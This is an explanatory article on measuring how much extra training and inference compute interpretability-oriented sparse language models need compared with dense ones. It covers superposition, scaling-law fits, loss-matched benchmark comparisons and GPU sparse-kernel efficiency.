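# Measuring the capability cost of interpretability-oriented sparse architectures

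## What is an interpretability-oriented sparse architecture, and why might it cost capability?

An interpretability-oriented sparse architecture is a neural network whose designers limit which parts can connect, or which can be active at once, so that a person can work out what each part does. Most of these networks are language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. An ordinary language model is dense, meaning that almost all of its numerical weights are nonzero and it uses them on every token. Sparse models usually predict text less well than dense models trained with the same amount of computation. This shortfall is their capability cost, and its size largely determines whether anyone could afford to build a useful model this way.

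### Why dense models are hard to read

A neuron in such a model takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting number, its activation, to later parts of the network. The obvious way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it strongly and look for what they share. This works for some image-model neurons, which detect curves and little else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons there are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal test to the definition. The neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must alter the model's behaviour on both. No single label fits a polysemantic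 neuron, and a connection between two such neurons does not translate into a readable rule.

The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, which a network can use to store more features than it has neurons. These features interfere with each other, so when one is present, those that overlap with it look faintly present too. Interference does less harm when features are rare, because two overlapping features seldom occur together and the nonlinear function can filter out faint signals. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to fit five features into two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present,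 but kept all five when each was absent 90% of the time.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can have other origins. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even perpendicular features make every neuron polysemantic if the whole set is rotated away from the neuron axes, and that polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. This matters for the capability cost because if neurons are polysemantic for lack of capacity, a network with more interpretable neurons must be larger to perform as well, whereas if they are polysemantic by an accident of training, a more interpretable network of the same size might do just as well.

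One response is to leave the dense model unchanged and search for its feature directions afterwards. This doesn't reduce the model's performance, but the resulting description is separate from the actual neurons and weights, and the search is itself a large engineering problem. The alternative, which Barez and colleagues call interpretability-by-design, is to train a model whose own parts are easier to read, usually by making it sparse.

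### Where the sparsity goes

Ignoring minor terms, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, one for each input-neuron pair, and its dense version performs a million multiplications per token.

Weight sparsity fixes most of those weights at zero. If 1 in 100 stays nonzero, the layer has 10,000 nonzero weights, about ten per neuron, and each neuron's ten are the same whatever the text. In principle the computer can skip 99% of the multiplications. A reader can list any neuron's ten inputs and trace each one to its source. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) keep roughly 1 weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. They also allow only 1 activation in 4 to be nonzero, so weight and activation sparsity can be combined.

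Activation sparsity restricts a layer's outputs but not its weights. For example, only 50 of a layer's 1,000 neurons can be nonzero on any one token, though the 50 can change from token to token. The layer still has to do its million multiplications to determine which 50 neurons stay active, so most of the saving in computation comes in the next layer, which has 50 nonzero inputs instead of 1,000. A reader gets a short list of active neurons for each token and, with luck, a narrow range of tokens that activate each neuron. But each neuron still has 1,000 incoming connections, so it is easier to see when a neuron is active than why.

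Expert sparsity activates neurons in groups. It could divide the 1,000 neurons into 100 experts of ten neurons each and add a router, which scores the experts on each token and picks five. The computer skips the other 95. None of the weights has to be zero, which is why Gao and colleagues class these mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense. A reader can inspect which tokens go to which expert, in the hope that each expert does one job. With experts this small, choosing them takes twice as much work as running them, because a simple router needs 100,000 weights (1,000 inputs times 100 experts) and the five chosen experts use 50,000 between them. With ten experts of 100 neurons, the router would need only 10,000.

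A model's size can therefore be measured in at least three ways. Total parameters are all the entries in the weight matrices, including zeros. Nonzero parameters leave out the zeros, and researchers write this count as L0. Active parameters are the ones the model uses on a given token. The example layer has the following counts.

| Version of the layer | Total | Nonzero (L0) | Active on one token |
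|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Weight-sparse, 1 weight in 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Activation-sparse, 50 neurons in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 here, then 50,000 of the next layer's million |
| Expert-sparse, 5 experts in 100, with router | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 | 150,000 |

The total and nonzero parameter counts can differ much more than this. If we widen the weight-sparse layer to 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons but keep only 10,000 nonzero weights, it has a hundred times as many total parameters as the dense layer but a hundredth as many nonzero ones. Gao and colleagues enlarge their models this way, adding width while L0 stays fixed. The added zeros help somewhat because the few nonzero weights can then be placed in more positions during training.

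### Loss, and how it falls with compute

Researchers mostly use loss to measure capability. If a model gives probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in twenty gives 3.0. A model's overall loss is the average over text it did not see in training, and lower is better. If one model's loss is 0.1 nats lower than another's, it gives the right token about 10% more probability, in a geometric average.

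Gao and colleagues define capability as pretraining loss. This is a reasonable choice because training minimises loss directly, every ordinary language model has one, and it changes smoothly, so it can distinguish two small models that would both score zero on a hard benchmark. But loss is an imperfect measure of capability. Two models with the same average loss can be good at different things, and a loss means little apart from the text and tokens used to measure it. Gao and colleagues trained their weight-sparse models on Python code, for example, so the models' losses can't be compared with losses on English prose.

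No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Expected loss equals the entropy of the data plus the divergence between the data's true distribution and the model's. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) gives this identity in the context of images, but it holds generally. Entropy is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. In language, the entropy of the next token given the preceding ones depends only on the data, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains. The loss above this floor is called the reducible loss, and it is the only part that a better architecture or a longer training run can lower.

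How it responds to compute is surprisingly regular. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fits the usual form of what researchers call a scaling law, which in slightly different letters is

$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on training, $E$ is the estimated floor, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to a series of training runs. A fuller version, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adopts, treats the loss as a function of model size and the number of training tokens, with a separate exponent for each. The exponents tend to be small. Take $b = 0.1$ as an illustration. Ten times the compute then removes about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about a thousand times the compute. A gap between two models that looks trivial in nats can therefore stand for a great deal of computing.

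Some researchers leave out the floor and fit a plain power law. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for ordinary models that predict one token after another, and uses the fitted line as the reference for judging other kinds of model. The two forms are hard to tell apart over a modest range of compute, but they diverge far outside it because a plain power law keeps falling towards zero.

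The common estimate of compute, $C$, which the scaling-collapse paper also uses, is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The parameter count is unambiguous for a dense model, but for the widened sparse layer above it could be either 100 million or 10,000, which would change the compute estimate by a factor of ten thousand.

### Why researchers expect a cost

Every weight-sparse network is also a dense network in which many weights are zero. Dense training can produce such a network but usually produces a different one. So, for a given width and depth, the best sparse network cannot have a lower training loss than the best dense one, and its loss will be higher unless a very sparse network happens to be among the best.

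Superposition gives a reason to think the difference is large. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network that shares its $n$ neurons among features probably performs like a much larger network of $kn$ neurons without sharing. For language, $k$ could be large, because models store facts about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens, and a neuron reserved for one such person would be inactive on almost all other text. In their toy networks, the same researchers could remove superposition fairly easily by adding a penalty on activations, but the loss rose because the networks no longer represented features below a certain importance. The toy models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also had lower losses under strong superposition than under weak superposition.

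Networks may share neurons among features both to store them and to compute with them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) contrasts this with monosemantic computation, in which each feature has its own neuron. Theorists have derived bounds on how many neurons this sharing can save. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, argues that superposition makes training more efficient and that monosemantic models might remain impractical to build until orders of magnitude more compute is available.

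### Why the cost is not inevitable

Elhage and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument from superposition, which is based on the number of neurons. They say the real constraint is the number of arithmetic operations. Suppose one neuron serves ten features, each present on one token in a thousand. The neuron is active on about 1% of tokens. If each feature had its own neuron instead, each of the ten neurons would be active on 0.1% of tokens, and total activity would be about the same. If a model only had to do arithmetic for its active neurons, the split would remove the interference without adding computation.

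No real model uses compute only for its active neurons, and the paper calls this limit "likely too optimistic". Mixture-of-experts models come closer, since neurons that deal with German need not run on French text. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted that such models would show less superposition. They mention a preliminary comparison that supports the general idea but, as Shi and colleagues observe, give no protocol or numbers. Four years after the prediction, Shi and colleagues had found no direct test of it.

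The nearest thing in their survey is an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into sparser sub-neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose on small logic tasks, and accuracy also rose in several image networks. Sparsity and capability therefore improved together, contrary to the pessimistic argument, but this is weak evidence about language models. Splitting neurons also increases the total number of parameters, so the comparison favors the sparse network if total parameters are what matter. Splitting the neurons at random worked about as well, which suggests that the gain comes mostly from having more, sparser neurons rather than from assigning each feature to the right one.

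How much sparsity reduces computation in practice depends on where the zeros fall. Expert sparsity leaves out whole blocks of weights, which processors can skip easily. Scattered zeros are harder to skip because standard hardware is built for full matrices and multiplies by zero as it would by any other number. The zeros in the weight-sparse transformers are scattered, and Gao and colleagues say that these models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparably capable dense ones, though they think better training methods and software could reduce that.

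## How is a gap in loss turned into a compute multiplier?

Weight-sparse transformers reportedly need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense models. This compute multiplier is the compute the interpretable model used, divided by the compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss. Researchers can easily record the compute their interpretable model used, but they may never have trained a dense model that reaches the same loss. They therefore usually have to estimate the dense model's compute from other dense models, and the estimate can easily be off by a factor of two.

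### What to hold equal

A comparison between a sparse and a dense model has to hold parameters, training tokens, compute or loss fixed, and the choice can change which model looks better.

A weight-sparse model is at a disadvantage against a dense model with the same total number of parameters, because fixing weights at zero can only restrict it. The result reverses when the two models have the same number of nonzero parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) trained text and image models in which 0%, 50%, 75% or 87.5% of the weights ended up as zeros. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, the sparser ones had lower losses, though the gains shrank quickly. But each sparse run started from a dense network and deleted its smallest weights during the middle half of training, so a 75%-sparse model with 10 million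 nonzero weights began with 40 million. The comparison doesn't count the extra compute needed to train that larger network. Over the same number of steps, training it takes four times as much compute as training a dense model with 10 million parameters, or about 2.1 times as much if the hardware could skip every zero as soon as it appeared.

Models trained on the same number of tokens can still differ in parameters or in compute per token. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained all their models, regardless of size, on 130 billion tokens. They took dense models, replaced some layers with up to 512 experts each, and had a router choose one expert per token. At every size, the routed models had lower loss than their dense counterparts and used almost the same compute per token. But they also had many times more parameters, which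 must be kept in memory whether or not a token uses them.

Tokens are easy to miscount as well. Frantar and colleagues give the example of an image model that trains on 100 million images, then on another 100 million during pruning. The pruned model has trained on 200 million images, so it should be compared with a dense model trained on 200 million, which will probably be considerably better than the dense model was before pruning.

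Comparing models at equal compute is closer to what a developer cares about, but the same compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. Frantar and colleagues argue that if someone prunes half the weights from a model trained for 100,000 steps, the result should be compared with a dense model of half the size trained for 200,000 steps, plus additional training to match the compute used for pruning. They add that it was unclear whether weight-sparse models could outperform dense ones at all under such strict conditions.

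Sparse models can need less compute than dense ones when fresh text runs out. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained sparse and dense language models on a limited stock of text, repeating it up to 16 times. With 1.3 billion unique tokens, they estimate that a sparse model with 0.68 billion nonzero parameters could match the best loss of a dense model with 2.60 billion, using about an eighth of the compute (a multiplier of about 0.12). This doesn't contradict the figure of 100 to 1,000. Dense models trained repeatedly on the same text eventually gain very little from more compute, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The sparsity was also mild, at about 60% zeros compared with 99.9% in the sparsest interpretable models, and Wu and colleagues chose it for efficiency.

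The remaining option is to hold loss equal and let compute vary, which gives the cost multiplier directly.

### Why researchers compare interpretability at equal loss

A weak model can look simple because it does very little. In the extreme case, a model that has learned only which token usually follows another would have tiny circuits but be too weak to be useful.

This problem arose in practice when Gao and colleagues varied the length of training. More training tokens lowered the loss of their weight-sparse models but generally made the circuits larger. If they had scored interpretability by circuit size alone, they could have improved the score by stopping training early.

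They therefore compared a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining losses. They also pruned both models to the same loss on each test task, since a circuit could otherwise be small because it did the task badly. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. This is good evidence that the difference isn't due to a weaker model, at least on the simple Python tasks they used. The matching is imperfect because two models with the same average loss may differ in how well they do one task. The model that does it better can lose more of its parts before its loss rises to the target.

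### From a loss gap to a multiplier

Suppose a sparse model has used compute $C$ and reached a loss $L_s$. The dense reference curve, the lowest loss that dense models reach at each compute budget, is

$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-g}$$

This is the scaling law introduced earlier, with $k$ and $g$ as its fitted constants and $E$ as the floor. At the same compute, the best dense model has the loss $L_d = E + kC^{-g}$, which rearranges to

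$$C = \left(\frac{k}{L_d - E}\right)^{1/g}$$

The dense model that only just matches the sparse one needs some other amount of compute, $C'$. It satisfies $L_s = E + kC'^{-g}$, so

$$C' = \left(\frac{k}{L_s - E}\right)^{1/g}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the multiplier $m$. The constant $k$ cancels.

$$m = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{L_s - E}{L_d - E}\right)^{1/g}$$

The formula raises the ratio of two reducible losses to a large power, which is 6.7 when $g = 0.15$. The table shows the compute multiplier for a gap of 0.1 nats at two levels of dense performance and two values of $g$.

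| Dense reducible loss | Sparse reducible loss | Multiplier if $g = 0.15$ | Multiplier if $g = 0.18$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 nats | 1.1 nats | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 nats | 0.4 nats | 6.8 | 4.9 |

The same 0.1 nats is a tenth of the reducible loss in the first row and a third of it in the second. So we can infer little about the compute multiplier from a gap in nats unless we also know how good the dense model is. Small measurement errors also matter more for better models. With $g = 0.15$, an error of 0.01 nats in the sparse model's loss changes the multiplier by about 6% in the first row and about 17% in the second.

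To see what these rows mean in practice, take the best-known fit for dense language models, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 alongside a model called Chinchilla. It adds a term for model size and a term for data to the floor:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives the original constants as $E = 1.6934$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$. With these constants, a well-proportioned dense model has a reducible loss of 1.0 at roughly 500 million parameters and 13 billion tokens. Lowering that loss to 0.3 takes about 17 billion parameters and 870 billion tokens, which is over 2,000 times the compute.

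The fit also implies a value for $g$. Compute is about $6ND$, so for a fixed budget any increase in $N$ means fewer tokens. At the best split, the size and data terms fall with compute at the same rate, and

$$g = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With exponents of 0.3392 and 0.2849, $g$ is about 0.155.

### How well anyone knows the dense curve

*Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the 2022 law to 240 data points from the original experiments and found significantly different values for $E$ and $\beta$, the two constants that most directly affect a multiplier.

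Suppose the dense loss is 2.0, the sparse loss is 2.1 and $g$ is 0.15. A floor of 1.70 gives the multiplier of 6.8 in the table, but a floor of 1.80 gives 15. In practice the error is usually smaller, because a fit with a higher floor needs a steeper curve to pass through the same points. If $g$ rises to 0.18 along with the floor, the multiplier is 9.5. $E$ and $g$ should therefore come from the same fit.

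Several technical choices also affect the fitted constants. The usual procedure, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), minimises the error in the logarithm of the loss and gives outlying runs less weight. It repeats the search from 4,500 combinations of initial values and keeps the best result. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that fitting the raw loss instead of its logarithm changes the estimates from the same 217 Chinchilla runs. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main Chinchilla results held under three different ways of counting the models' parameters.

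The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula and compares it with the Chinchilla formula on several collections of training runs. On one collection, the two fit almost equally well ($R^2$ values of 0.998 and 0.995), but the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large when extrapolating to larger models. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a curve will be accurate far beyond the data.

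Researchers can avoid most of this simply by training a few dense models whose losses lie just above and just below the sparse model's, then interpolating to find $C'$, which doesn't require knowing $E$. The formula is most useful when someone has published only a gap in loss. Using it is riskiest when the matching dense model lies outside the range that anyone has trained.

### Extra tokens and extra compute

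It is tempting to train a sparse and a dense model of the same size, count how many tokens each needs to reach a given loss, and call the ratio the cost. This measures something narrower than the cost multiplier. It leaves out any extra computation per token, and it assumes that the dense model has a sensible size for the loss in question. The full multiplier is a product of three ratios:

$$m = \frac{D_s}{D_d} \times \frac{c_s}{c_d} \times \frac{C_d}{C^*}$$

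Here $D_s$ and $D_d$ are the tokens that the sparse and dense models used, and $c_s$ and $c_d$ are their compute per token. $C_d$ is the total compute of the dense model in the comparison, and $C^*$ is the least compute a dense model of any size needs to reach the same loss. The last ratio can't be below 1. If the dense baseline uses compute inefficiently, leaving the ratio out makes the sparse model look more compute-efficient than it is.

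In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built the ParityTransformer, whose layers pass information through a sparse bottleneck, and trained a 1.31-billion-parameter version on 20 billion tokens. A dense model of the same size got within 1% of its loss after 3.0 billion tokens, so the token ratio is 6.7.

But 3.0 billion tokens is only 2.3 per parameter, so this dense model is far too large for the amount of data it was trained on. On the Chinchilla fit, a dense model with about 330 million parameters could reach the same loss from 7.8 billion tokens with two-thirds of the compute. The last ratio would then be about 1.5, and the multiplier about 10 before we count any extra work per token. The size of this correction is rough because the Chinchilla models used different text and a different training method, but its direction is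 much more certain.

A dense baseline can also be undertrained if its run stops before the learning rate falls. The learning rate is the size of each update to the weights. Training runs usually lower it towards the end, and the loss often drops noticeably when they do. Mack and colleagues trained another dense model of the same size with a plan for 26 billion tokens and stopped it at 6.82 billion, once its loss was within 1% of the ParityTransformer's. According to the planned schedule, the learning rate had not yet started to fall. Measured against this run, the token ratio would be 2.9 instead of 6.7. They sensibly based their estimate on the 3.0-billion-token run, which finished its schedule, but a less careful team could have used the stopped run and more than halved the ratio without changing the sparse model.

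*Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that different amounts of hyperparameter tuning for compressed models and their uncompressed baselines can also skew results "in a major way". Hyperparameters are settings the researcher chooses, such as the learning rate. The bias can go in either direction. People have spent years finding good settings for dense transformers, so a new sparse design may seem to need more compute partly because nobody has tuned it as well. The sparse model may also be the wrong size for its compute budget. The fairest multiplier would compare the best sparse model with the best dense one, but searching for both takes a lot of compute.

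### Effective parameters and compute-equivalent gain

Researchers in other areas had already used much the same idea under other names. Clark and colleagues defined a routed model's effective parameter count as the number of parameters a dense model would need to perform equally well. Their law for the loss includes an interaction between model size and the number of experts, so the same number of experts multiplies the effective size by different amounts in models of different sizes. The count also doesn't directly measure training compute, because all their models were trained on the same number of tokens.

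For weight sparsity the relation is simpler. The law that Frantar and colleagues fitted is

$$L = \frac{F(S)}{N^{b}} + \left(\frac{a_D}{D}\right)^{b_D} + c$$

where $S$ is the fraction of zeros, $N$ the number of nonzero parameters, $D$ the amount of data, and $c$ the floor. The factor $F(S)$ shrinks as sparsity rises but levels off. To find the dense model with the same loss, set its size term equal to the sparse model's and solve for the number of parameters, which gives

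$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\left(\frac{F(0)}{F(S)}\right)^{1/b}$$

Sparsity thus multiplies the size of the model by a number that depends on neither $N$ nor $D$. Frantar and colleagues checked the law by pruning a text model with 2.3 billion parameters until 75% of them were zero. The model was much larger than those used in the fit, and its loss came close to the prediction. However, they didn't fit the law at sparsities close to those of interpretable models. Even with 1 weight in 64 left, performance was sometimes slightly worse than at lower sparsity, which the formula cannot reproduce.

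*Compression Scaling Laws* generalises this into an effective parameter multiplier that covers both sparsity and storing weights at lower precision. A compressed model with $N$ parameters behaves like an ordinary model with $eN$ parameters, where $e$ depends on the architecture and the type of compression. The formula is less well supported for sparsity, since *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) notes that the earlier work concentrated on precision and fitted sparsity only in limited experiments.

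An effective parameter multiplier $e$ converts to a compute multiplier of $1/e$ if the computer does the full arithmetic for all $N$ parameters. Training the compressed model on $D$ tokens then takes $6ND$ of compute, while the equivalent dense model reaches the same loss with $6eND$. For example, if a sparse model works as well as a dense one half its size, it takes twice as much compute to train to a given loss. This ratio is the same at every scale only because $e$ is assumed to be constant, so it isn't evidence that the real compute multiplier stays constant.

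*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) uses compute to measure improvements made after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. A sparse architecture's compute multiplier is the reciprocal of this gain, so an architecture that needs 10 times as much training compute to match a dense model has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.1. However, Davidson and colleagues measured performance on benchmarks, and they note that different techniques help with different tasks. An architecture could likewise have very different multipliers for loss and for arithmetic.

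### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

If sparse and dense models with the same loss are good at different things, a loss-based multiplier does not measure how much more compute a sparse model needs to match a dense model's capabilities. There are only a few direct tests of whether models with the same loss differ in this way.

Gao and colleagues compared the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens and found them about as strongly correlated as the losses of dense models trained with different random seeds. The seed determines the random choices in training, and researchers normally treat models that differ only in seed as interchangeable. So the sparse models seem to have high loss on the same tokens as the dense ones. I would expect much of this correlation between any two competent models, though, because some tokens are much easier to predict than others. A model could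 be much worse at some rare skill without noticeably lowering the correlation.

The work on a circuit for closing brackets gives more specific evidence. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the preceding text, which suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists caused this error in both the sparse model and similarly capable dense models, so the two kinds of model share a particular weakness as well as an average score. This is one example, from small models trained on Python.

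Mack and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on their roughly loss-matched models. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a word that is predictable only from the wider context. Perplexity on the Pile, a varied collection of text, is another measure of prediction error, and lower is better. The models' training data and validation loss both came from a different collection, FineWeb-Edu.

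| Model | Validation loss | Pile perplexity | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParityTransformer, 1.3 billion parameters | 2.808 | 17.65 | 0.385 | 0.311 |
| The same with auxiliary losses | 2.842 | 18.56 | 0.376 | 0.264 |
| Dense, 1.3 billion | 2.828 | 18.23 | 0.370 | 0.293 |
| ParityTransformer, three levels, 203 million | 3.133 | 25.89 | 0.360 | 0.233 |
| ParityTransformer, two levels, 203 million | 3.158 | 24.57 | 0.350 | 0.219 |
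| Dense, 205 million | 3.135 | 26.43 | 0.346 | 0.229 |

The plain large ParityTransformer does slightly better than the dense model on every metric, which is consistent with its slightly lower loss. Mack and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck puts no obvious limit on capabilities. This seems fair for models of this size, but they also make the stronger claim that ParityTransformers match or beat the dense baseline on every metric, which isn't true of all the models in the table.

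The most important exception is the large model with auxiliary losses, which are extra training objectives meant to make its features more selective and easier to interpret. Its validation loss is only 0.014 nats worse than the dense model's, but its LAMBADA accuracy is 0.264, compared with 0.293 for the dense model. Mack and colleagues used this model, rather than the stronger plain one, for most of their interpretability experiments at this scale, so the second row has the benchmark scores that correspond to most of those results.

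Even when the small models are ranked by prediction error, the order can depend on the text used. The two-level ParityTransformer's loss is 0.023 nats higher than the dense model's on validation text but about 0.07 nats lower on the Pile.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the architecture. Each ParityTransformer was trained on 20 billion tokens, several times as many as its dense counterpart, and training on more text could help with unfamiliar text even when the validation losses match. It is also unclear which large dense model was benchmarked. The results table lists 3.0 billion training tokens for it, but according to the appendix, the benchmarks used the run that stopped at 6.82 billion. Each row reflects a single training run with no error bars, so differences of one or two percentage points may be noise.

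Matched loss is still the best common measure for these models, and tests so far haven't shown sparse models to be drastically worse than expected from their losses. But the drop on LAMBADA is large enough that a multiplier computed from loss shouldn't be used as the multiplier for any particular task.

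## Which costs does a compute figure include?

The multiplier formulas use each model's compute as an input. For a dense model, six operations per parameter per token is a good estimate, because the hardware performs about that many. A weight-sparse model has two parameter counts, total and nonzero, and neither determines how long it takes to run. The same model's compute can therefore look small by one count and very large by the other.

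### One model, several multipliers

Nominal operations involve nonzero weights. Executed operations include everything the hardware computes, including multiplications by zero. The models that Gao and colleagues use to plot loss against circuit size have between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, but roughly 10 million to 1 billion total parameters. Widening a model across that whole range while keeping the number of nonzero weights (L0) fixed leaves its nominal operations per token unchanged, but increases its executed operations about a hundredfold if the hardware doesn't skip multiplications by zero.

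Wall-clock time also depends on how fast the hardware performs each operation and on work other than multiplication. After every update, Gao and colleagues find the largest weights in each matrix and zero the rest, and they do something similar for activations. These steps took a significant share of their training time, but a count of multiplications would omit them.

Inference is the use of a finished model, and the compute it takes per token doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. If a sparse model is the same size as its dense match but needed ten times as many training tokens, its training multiplier is 10 and its inference multiplier is 1. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token and training takes about six, so total inference compute exceeds training compute once the model has processed more than about three times as many tokens in use as in training.

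These counts differ substantially for the sparse model in Wu and colleagues' comparison, which has 0.68 billion nonzero weights at about 60% sparsity, implying about 1.7 billion in total. The dense model has 2.60 billion. Wu and colleagues define both a nominal and an executed count of training compute but don't say which one gives their eightfold saving. They probably used the nominal count, because their fitted law gives an eightfold saving on the executed count only if the dense model makes far more passes through the text than the 16 they tested. If they used the nominal count, the multipliers are as follows.

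| Cost | Sparse model relative to dense model |
|---|---|
| Training, nominal operations | 0.12 |
| Training, executed operations | 0.31 |
| Inference per token, nominal operations | 0.26 |
| Inference per token, executed operations | 0.65 |
| Weight memory, storing every zero | 0.65 |
| Weight memory, storing nonzero weights and their positions | 0.78 |

The last row is higher than the one above it because the positions of the nonzero weights also take up memory. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that a common format for scattered weights needs 1.5 times the memory of a dense matrix when half the weights are nonzero, so each nonzero weight takes as much memory as three dense entries. With 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, the same format would need about 0.3% of the dense memory, so very sparse models need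 little storage after training.

### Why GPUs handle scattered zeros badly

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most language models, get most of their speed from tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. According to Gao and colleagues, a recent Nvidia GPU first copies a tile, a rectangular block of neighbouring numbers, from main memory into fast memory on the chip. The tensor cores then multiply tiles in pieces of up to 128 by 256, and the GPU writes the results back. This is fast because the chip can treat every number in a tile the same way.

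A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons has 100 million weights. If 1 in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are placed at random, a tile of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 of them on average. The chance that a tile is completely empty is less than one in a trillion, so the GPU has to load and multiply every tile. With blocks of 16 by 16 weights, about 77% would be empty. Skipping those would cut the work by a factor of about 4, compared with 1,000 if the GPU could skip every zero weight.

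The GPU also has general-purpose arithmetic units, called CUDA cores, which don't need tiles and can work on the nonzero weights alone. But on Nvidia's H100 they can perform only about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion for the tensor cores. At those speeds, the tensor cores would take 0.2 microseconds per token for the 200 million operations in the dense version of the layer (one multiplication and one addition per weight). The CUDA cores would take 0.0033 microseconds for the sparse version's 200,000 nominal operations. The sparse layer is therefore at most about 60 times faster, even though it uses a thousand times fewer operations.

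By this arithmetic, CUDA cores should be faster whenever fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found them faster only below about 1%, which suggests that fetching scattered numbers slows them by roughly another factor of six. If the same slowdown applied with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, the layer would run about 10 times faster than its dense version.

Another option is 2:4 sparsity, a pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Tensor cores have a mode for this pattern that can at most double their speed. Almost every group of four in the example layer fits the pattern, but the chip still processes two weights from each group, so it does 500 times the nominal work. In practice, Gao and colleagues got less than double the speed.

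They also argue that the problem isn't limited to today's GPUs. A chip that handles weights individually needs wiring to connect any memory location to any arithmetic unit, and a dense chip can use that space for more arithmetic. They conclude that weight-sparse models can never match dense ones in kernel efficiency (a kernel is the program that runs a computation such as matrix multiplication on the chip). This claim concerns the speed of each useful operation, so a sparse model could still be faster overall if it needed few enough of them.

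### Why training stays mostly dense

Training involves three multiplications per layer. The first computes the layer's outputs, the second passes the error back to its inputs, and the third computes the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight. The first two use the sparse weight matrix, but the third multiplies two dense matrices and produces a gradient for each of the 100 million weights, including the zeros. Gao and colleagues need the gradients for the zero weights because they choose which weights to keep again at each step, and a zero weight can return only if an update makes it large enough. Perfect sparse kernels would therefore cut the layer's training work from 600 million operations per token to 200.4 million, a factor of 3.

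Adam, the usual method for updating weights, also stores two running averages for every weight. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important of these averages, but this made training noticeably worse.

| Cost for the example layer | Dense | 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, nominal operations per token | 200 million | 200,000 | 1,000 times |
| Outputs, executed operations on ordinary tensor cores | 200 million | 200 million | None |
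| Outputs, best-case time per token | 0.2 microseconds | 0.0033 microseconds | About 60 times |
| Training operations per token, perfect sparse kernels | 600 million | 200.4 million | 3 times |
| Running averages that Adam stores | 200 million | 200 million | None |

The table still makes the sparse layer look better than it is, because training doesn't start sparse. Gao and colleagues begin with a dense network and reduce the number of nonzero weights linearly over the first 50% of training, or 80% for their largest, sparsest models. Averaged over the whole run, 25% to 40% of the weights are nonzero, so even a chip that skipped every zero with no overhead would reduce training compute by a factor of only 2.5 to 4. Calculating nominal training compute from the final L0 would understate it by a factor of 250 or more.

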